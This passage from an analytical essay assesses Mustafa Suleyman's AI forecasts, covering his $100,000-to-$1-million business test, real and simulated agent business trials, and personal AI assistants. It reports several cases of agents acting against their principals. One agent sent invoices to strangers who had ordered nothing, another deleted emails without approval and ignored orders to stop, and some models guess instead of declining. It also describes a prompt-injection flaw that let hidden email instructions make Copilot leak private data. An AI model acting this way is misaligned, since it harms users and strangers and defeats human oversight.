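At Davos in January 2024, Suleyman described the test as acting like an entrepreneur who invents, makes and sells a product at a profit, without naming a sum of money. Mok (2024), in *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor*, quotes him as "pretty sure" that this ability would be cheap and widely available within five years. The World Economic Forum's article, Fell's *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs* (2024), gives a looser timeframe of "within the next decade".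 In December 2025, he expected an AI to pass the test within two years, according to notes on a podcast interview, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025).

| Forecast | What he expected | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, July 2023 | A pass, possibly in as little as two years | July 2025 at the earliest | Not met by then |
| Book, September 2023 | A pass with a few minor human interventions | September 2024 | Missed |
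| Book, September 2023 | A fully autonomous pass | September 2026 to September 2028 | Open |
| Davos, January 2024 | The ability to run a business, cheap and widely available | January 2029 | Open |
| Podcast, December 2025 | A pass | December 2027 | Open |

Suleyman effectively conceded that the one-year forecast had failed when he called ACI the next big milestone he was watching for in January 2026, as Agarwal (2026) reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The expected date of a pass has also moved back, from about two years away in mid-2023 to still about two years away at the end of 2025.

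### What "make $1 million" means

The instruction is ambiguous, and its difficulty depends heavily on the reading. The figures below are only illustrative.

If "make" refers to sales, an AI could pass the test without making a profit. Suppose it buys $100,000 of goods, sells them for $250,000, sets aside $100,000 to restock and repeats this three times. After four cycles it has sold $1 million of goods that cost $400,000. If advertising, shipping and platform fees come to $150,000 a cycle, they use up the other $600,000.

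If all the money is reinvested each time, growing it tenfold in four cycles requires a return of about 78 percent per cycle after all costs, since the fourth root of 10 is about 1.78. The balance would go from $100,000 to about $178,000, $316,000, $562,000 and then $1 million. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* treats the target as $1 million of profit, which means ending with $1.1 million and earning about 82 percent a cycle.

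Suleyman's later wording settles some of this. He asked for a "10X return on investment" in an interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who quotes him in *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*. In the January 2026 version, the test is whether an agent can "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million. High sales alone would no longer be enough. But the test no longer requires a retail platform or sets a limit of a few months, so an agent could pass through a slower business or financial speculation.

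*Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, has more usable criteria. Starting with at most $100,000, the AI must make a net income of $1 million on a retail web platform within 12 months. It must be the final decision-maker, and its owners may do only what the law requires a human to do. With monthly reinvestment, the AI would need a return of about 22 percent a month.

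### Trials with real money

Nobody appears to have publicly run the test as Suleyman wrote it, with $100,000 and several months. Most of the closest trials gave each business $1,000 or less.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks became rare. But the model never had to find customers, because they worked in the building.

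Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, tested this. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three leading models each founded five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours from November 30. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited messages and selling anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

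| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 found things people would pay for, mainly energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programs. Its funeral business took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, more than any other business in the trial.

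Fable may have been closer to breaking even than the table suggests, though still far from a tenfold return. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4 percent for businesses run by humans. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $940 more, nearly covering its total loss of $1,013 if the extra orders cost little to fill.

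According to Faisal, the rules allowed no human help. But some seems to have been available, because GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times and the other models sent a person some tasks that Gemini 4 Neon did itself. The trial was harder than Suleyman's test because three days is very little time to build a business, but easier because its 24-hour delivery rule left out most of the work of designing a physical product and having a factory make it.

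Bottleneck Labs, which also runs agents in real businesses, gave its agents more freedom, and they behaved worse. In its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the company gave an agent 24 hours, a Mac, $350 and an existing iPhone app called GutCheck, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Users rose from 61 to 66, with no new revenue. After failing to post on Reddit or set up ads on Apple's and Meta's platforms, the agent ordered a $99.50 campaign that paid 50 testers to use the app and encouraged them to buy it. It also got unplanned human help when the founder of a patient-support forum agreed to post about the app on its behalf.

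The headline gives a loss of $447, but the cash balance fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs counted that cost as a loss in its next trial. The distinction matters because Suleyman doesn't specify who pays for the computing in his test. This agent processed 320.7 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read, in one day.

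The next trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers and spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on computing. Almost all of them chose to sit idle most of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered anything. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and canceled the invoices. If some recipients had paid, a test based only on the bank balance would have counted the money as earnings, so it was useful that Suleyman specified "legally".

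Early results can be misleading, as one larger trial shows. In 2026 Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent named Mona in charge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was enthusiastic two weeks after the café opened. But ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

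### Why models do better in a simulation

AI models already multiply their money more than tenfold in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, restock and handle refunds, and some suppliers try to cheat it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, about 31 times the initial $500. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,181.87, and the model in tenth place finished with more than 14 times its starting money.

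These returns would not scale to $100,000, since one machine can sell only so many snacks however much its owner invests. But they are relevant to the obstacles Suleyman named in 2023, which were mainly planning over many steps and reliable memory. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models keep working steadily to the end.

The simulation supplies customers according to the season, the weather and the price. In the real trials, finding customers was the main difficulty. All 12 sales in *Make Me a Million-Bench* came through Google's advertising, and Bottleneck Labs' seven agents attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. Some of the difficulty comes from rules that keep bots out of websites and payment systems. Suleyman would let a human open the bank account, and a human could presumably get past some of the other barriers too, so trials without such help may understate how close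 the models are to passing his test. But the lack of help probably does not explain most of the gap, because help with accounts and access would not have made more people want what the agents were selling.

### Claims that an AI has already passed

No documented case meets Manifold's criteria. Someone with an agent that could meet them would have a reason to keep quiet, but an AI company would have at least as strong a reason to advertise it.

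Diamandis argues that an AI called Truth Terminal has already passed the test. The researcher Andy Ayrey released it on X in 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It then promoted a cryptocurrency called GOAT. GOAT's market value rose above $800 million, and Truth Terminal's own holdings grew to more than $1 million.

Truth Terminal did succeed, rather strangely, at getting attention, but it does not pass the 2023 test. It designed no product, dealt with no manufacturer and sold nothing on a retail platform. Its wealth came from a speculative rise in the price of a coin it had not created. It is harder to rule out under the looser 2026 wording, which is a good reason to prefer the original wording.

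If a founder uses AI agents but chooses the product and decides where the money goes, the profit does not show that the AI could have earned it alone. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who use agents instead of employees for work such as answering sales emails and monitoring finances. These firms resemble the companies Suleyman predicted, run by AI with "a small team of human managers", and may matter more to the economy than a formal pass of the test would.

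### Whether the test measures capability

Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objects that most people would fail, so by this standard most people aren't intelligent. Suleyman has an answer, since he says the test is about what a system can do, not whether it is intelligent. But the objection still exposes a mismatch with his definition of ACI, because a system could handle a wide range of complex tasks, as the definition requires, and be no better than the average person at starting companies. Passing the test would be strong evidence of ACI, but failing it would be much weaker evidence that a system falls short.

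Hackaday also suggests that a simple spreadsheet script for picking investments might pass. The original test rules this out by requiring retail sales, but the 2026 version does not, which makes luck a serious problem. Someone making only fair bets can turn $100,000 into $1 million up to one time in ten. If ten agents with no skill each tried this, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one would succeed, and the successful one would get the publicity. Three successes in three attempts would be much better evidence, because luck alone would produce that only one time in a thousand.

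Profit also depends on the market. The same agent might do well with a new product before Christmas and badly in January, and *Make Me a Million-Bench* ran during the holiday season. Human entrepreneurs with the same money, rules and time would provide a fair comparison, but none of these trials included them.

Competition also complicates the Davos forecast. If capable business agents become cheap and widely available, thousands of them will look for the same profitable products and drive down the returns. Even if the first such agent made a tenfold return, equally good ones could not do so a year later. Suleyman's test would therefore detect the arrival of ACI only while ACI is rare.

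### Human-level performance within three years

The book's other claim about capability with a deadline is broader. Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote that AI was on course for "human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks" within three years, or by about September 2026. Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) paraphrased this as a machine that could replicate human intelligence, which is a much stronger claim.

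METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures some of the progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. These are largely software tasks, though, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs.

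AI has gone well past ordinary human performance in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

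This is nearly the reverse of the order Suleyman expected. According to the notes in *Moonshots EP 216*, he thought science would be harder for AI than his business test, because discovery requires new knowledge while companies have plenty of records to learn from. Mathematics is only one part of science, but he seems to have underrated how much it helps that a computer can check every step of a proof. An agent running a new shop, by contrast, may wait days for a sale and then not know why the customer bought.

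There is also evidence against the forecast. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) consists of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) instead calls the model "proto-AGI", because it has not shown robust human-level ability across the full range of real life or superiority at most economically valuable work.

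As the book words it, the forecast has mostly come true for work done on a computer, especially when someone can check the result. The phrase "a very wide range" is vague enough to allow many exceptions, and Suleyman does not say whether human-level means an average person or an expert. Marketplace's stronger version has not come true, and the failed businesses are part of the evidence against it.

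The book also forecasts dexterous robots that people can program in plain English and buy for the price of a microwave. The *Book review* quotes it as calling them "utterly inevitable" within twenty years, so the forecast is not due until 2043.

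## A personal AI chief of staff for everyone within five years

Suleyman also forecast that everyone would have a personal AI that works like a chief of staff, the aide who organizes an executive's time and decides what needs attention. In early September 2023, as the book came out, he told CNBC that within five years everybody would have an AI that "knows you", is "super smart" and "understands your personal history", according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Tech Newsday's *DeepMind's co-founder predicts AI assistants for everyone within 5 years* (2023) adds that the AI would help people plan their day and prioritize their time. The five-year period ends in September 2028.

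The prediction that everyone will have a personal AI chief of staff within five years comes from Suleyman's interviews, not the book. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes*, he predicts instead that "within the next couple of years" people in any job will be able to consult "an on-demand expert". By about September 2025, when that was due, chatbots offered advice on almost any job, though not always at an expert's standard. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Suleyman said of Copilot's medical answers that "you can't rely on it yet". According to Penguin's description of the book, AIs "will organise your life", but it gives no date.

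### Pi, Copilot and Suleyman's interest in the forecast

In 2023 Suleyman was selling a product meant to make the forecast come true, an assistant called Pi that his company, Inflection, had launched in May. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, reported that Pi did not write code or school essays and was mainly good for conversation. By September Suleyman said that Pi would "evolve to become a chief of staff for your life", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman left Google*. He expected it to take actions for its users in 2024.

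Pi never became a personal chief of staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and Inflection turned to business customers. Pi had reached 1 million daily users, according to *In 5 Years, Everyone Will Have an AI Companion, Says Mustafa Suleyman* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Suleyman ran the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, for two years. In March 2026 Microsoft put Jacob Andreou in charge of both the consumer and business versions, which left Suleyman to concentrate on building models (Reuters, *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push*, 2026). Panda attributes the change to slower adoption than Microsoft had expected (*Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot*, 2026).

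Suleyman had a commercial reason to predict that everybody would soon have an assistant. That is a good reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't make it wrong. Sellers exaggerate, but they also know what their engineers are about to release. Bill Gates made a similar prediction in November 2023, which Taylor (2023) reported alongside Suleyman's, but Gates had invested in Inflection, so his agreement adds little. Anyone can check the forecast without trusting either of them by counting users, comparing prices and testing what the assistants do.

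### From chief of staff to companion

In January 2026 Suleyman made a similar forecast, again with a five-year deadline. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Predicts 'Personal AI Companions' For Everyone* places it at Davos on January 20, but Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI Chief says we'll have intimate AI companions within 5 years* includes a post on X from January 15 that quotes it, so he must have said it earlier. The new deadline is January 2031, more than two years after the first one.

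The date moved partly because the idea became more ambitious. The assistant Suleyman predicted in 2023 would organize, prioritize and plan, while the companion of 2026 "will see what you see, hear what you hear" and feel like an "ever-present aid or friend". An essay he wrote for Time after joining Microsoft describes something between the two, a companion that carries out tasks on a computer and sees what its user sees online, and that will "eventually" see the world beyond the browser.

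The 2031 forecast could fail without the 2028 one failing, because an assistant can rearrange a calendar without seeing what its user sees. The companion also needs hardware that few people have. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's smart glasses, sold about 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. Two months before the companion forecast, Suleyman had described a personal AI worn in the ear, with a camera, as "still a bit of a way off", though he was sure of it by 2040. Glasses or a phone could serve the same purpose sooner, but sales would have to grow enormously for everyone to have an AI that shares their sight by 2031.

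Suleyman predicted in 2023 that everyone would have an AI assistant, and that it would be cheap, know its user's history and act on the user's behalf. The rest of this section covers how each of these four predictions stands.

### Whether everyone has one

Suleyman seems to have meant "everyone" literally. He told the Associated Press (2023) that "everyone on the planet" would get "broadly equal access to intelligence".

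More than a billion people, roughly one in eight, now use AI. OpenAI alone reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. No earlier consumer software spread this fast, but most people still don't use AI, and many can't use an online assistant because they are offline. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that tracks internet access, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. About 240 million had come online over the previous year. At that pace, about 1.5 billion would still be offline in September 2028, so the forecast, taken literally, will almost certainly fail.

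If the prediction means only that everyone with an internet connection can get an assistant if they want one, it is already close to true for chatbots but much further from true for anything like a chief of staff. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a fair test because it works inside the email, calendar and documents that office workers already use. GeekWire put its paying users at 15 million in March 2026. Microsoft has about 450 million paid business subscriptions to the underlying software, so about 3 percent of them included the assistant. Employers usually decide whether to buy it, and some workers without it use a free chatbot, but that share is still low for a product Microsoft has promoted so heavily.

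### What it costs

The forecast has been most accurate on price. Suleyman predicts that "world class expertise" will cost "20 bucks a month". ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all have free versions, and the standard paid plans cost about $20 a month.

Twenty dollars is far less than a human assistant earns in a day in a rich country, but it is more than a fifth of a month's income for somebody living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty.

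Free versions are also weakest at the work a chief of staff does. OpenAI first released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, only to paying customers. It first offered Pulse, which prepares a personal briefing each morning, on its $200-a-month plan. Companies often make such features cheaper later, but carrying out a task costs more than answering a question because the model has to read pages, try things and check the results. A personal assistant would need far less computing than Bottleneck Labs' business agents did, but running one all day would probably still cost more than a free service could earn from advertising.

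### What it remembers

Leading assistants now keep some record of their users. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations as well as facts the user asked it to save. Since January 2026, Google has let some Gemini subscribers connect their Gmail, photos and search history to the assistant. Copilot connects to Gmail, calendars and Dropbox, and Suleyman says it can warn a user planning a weekend trip about an appointment already in their calendar.

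Suleyman said in November 2025 that Copilot "doesn't have infinite perfect memory" but keeps "specific durable facts", such as a liking for pineapple on pizza. His interviewer, Marina Mogilko, complained that other assistants kept forgetting her measurements when she shopped for clothes. Users can read, correct and delete what Copilot has stored, but this gives them another thing to manage.

As worded in 2023, this condition is mostly met for people who connect their accounts. An assistant that can search ten years of email has access to more of its user's history than most human assistants do. But it often lacks information that nobody wrote down, such as which client would be offended by a postponed lunch.

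### What it does

Suppose an airline cancels a 7 a.m. flight to Chicago. The traveler has a client meeting there at 2 p.m., a dinner at 7 and a hotel booking.

A traveler using a chatbot has to notice the flight cancellation, open the app and describe the situation. The chatbot can then list later flights, explain the refund rules and draft an apology to the client, but the traveler still has to book the flight, send the apology and call the restaurant.

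An AI chief of staff would act on the airline's email before the traveler woke up. It would check the calendar, find that only one other flight arrives in time for the meeting, and account for the traveler's refusal to take short connections. If that flight fell within an agreed spending limit, the AI would book it, then change the car, tell the hotel about the late arrival and claim the refund. If no flight arrived in time, it would ask the traveler whether to move the meeting or hold it by video, because that decision affects somebody else's day.

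Today's assistants can do most of these steps one at a time. ChatGPT agent can navigate a booking site and fill in the forms, and it asks for confirmation before a purchase. Doing all of the steps without a prompt is harder because errors accumulate. If a job takes eight steps and each has a 95 percent chance of going right, independently of the others, the whole job goes right only 66 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to 92 percent, but about one in every 13 cancellations would still lead to a ruined trip unless somebody caught the mistake.

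Few people seem to delegate this much. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, is the best evidence on what people do with ChatGPT. It classified messages sent up to June 2025 and found that about 49 percent asked for information or advice and 40 percent asked for a piece of work. That work was mostly text, plans or code for the user to take away, rather than tasks like making a booking or sending an email. The study ended just before ChatGPT agent came out, so delegation has probably grown since. The forecast depends most on how many people let an assistant send messages or spend money, but AI companies seldom publish that number, though they regularly announce how many people use their assistants.

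### Reliability

In the November 2025 interview, Suleyman recalled predicting that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, would be "largely eliminated", and said "pretty much they are". Tests by Artificial Analysis a year later contradict this for some leading models. Its AA-Omniscience test uses factual questions to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

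| Model | Guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The OpenAI figure comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Each figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. If a model with the 59 percent rate got 60 questions out of 100 right, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrong and decline about 16.

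An assistant that can look up a flight number in an email has less need to guess, so these rates overstate how often it would get a booking wrong. They matter more when the answer isn't in the inbox, such as whether a meeting can move. An assistant that guesses in that case will cause more trouble than one that asks. The low Gemini rates show that capable models don't have to guess often.

Agents can also act against their users' instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked at Meta on AI alignment (keeping AI under human control), described asking OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. It started deleting emails without approval and ignored Yue's messages telling it to stop, until Yue reached the computer and shut it down. Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction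 to wait. One person's experience is little evidence of how common such failures are.

### Privacy and security

An AI chief of staff needs access to email, calendars and payment details, which makes it a good target for attackers. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed this. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, those instructions could make it send private data to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

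Models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from text written by strangers, and fixing one flaw does not remove this weakness. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, which exploits it, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Companies limit the damage by making the assistant ask before it sends or buys something. But each request returns a little of the work to the user, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

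Suleyman told Mogilko he did not worry about an AI knowing too much about people if it was useful and had a purpose, and compared this to phones using their owners' location. The comparison fits the 2023 assistant fairly well but the companion less so, because the companion would also see and hear its user's friends and colleagues, who have not agreed to this.

### AI as a friend

404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. But having used a chatbot for company is far less than having a companion that shares one's whole day. The study also doesn't show what these young people's parents and grandparents will want.

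Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the study does not show that AI caused it. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, or something else, such as moving to a new town, could lead to both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign some of them to use an AI companion. About 93 percent of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI as a friend also have a human one.
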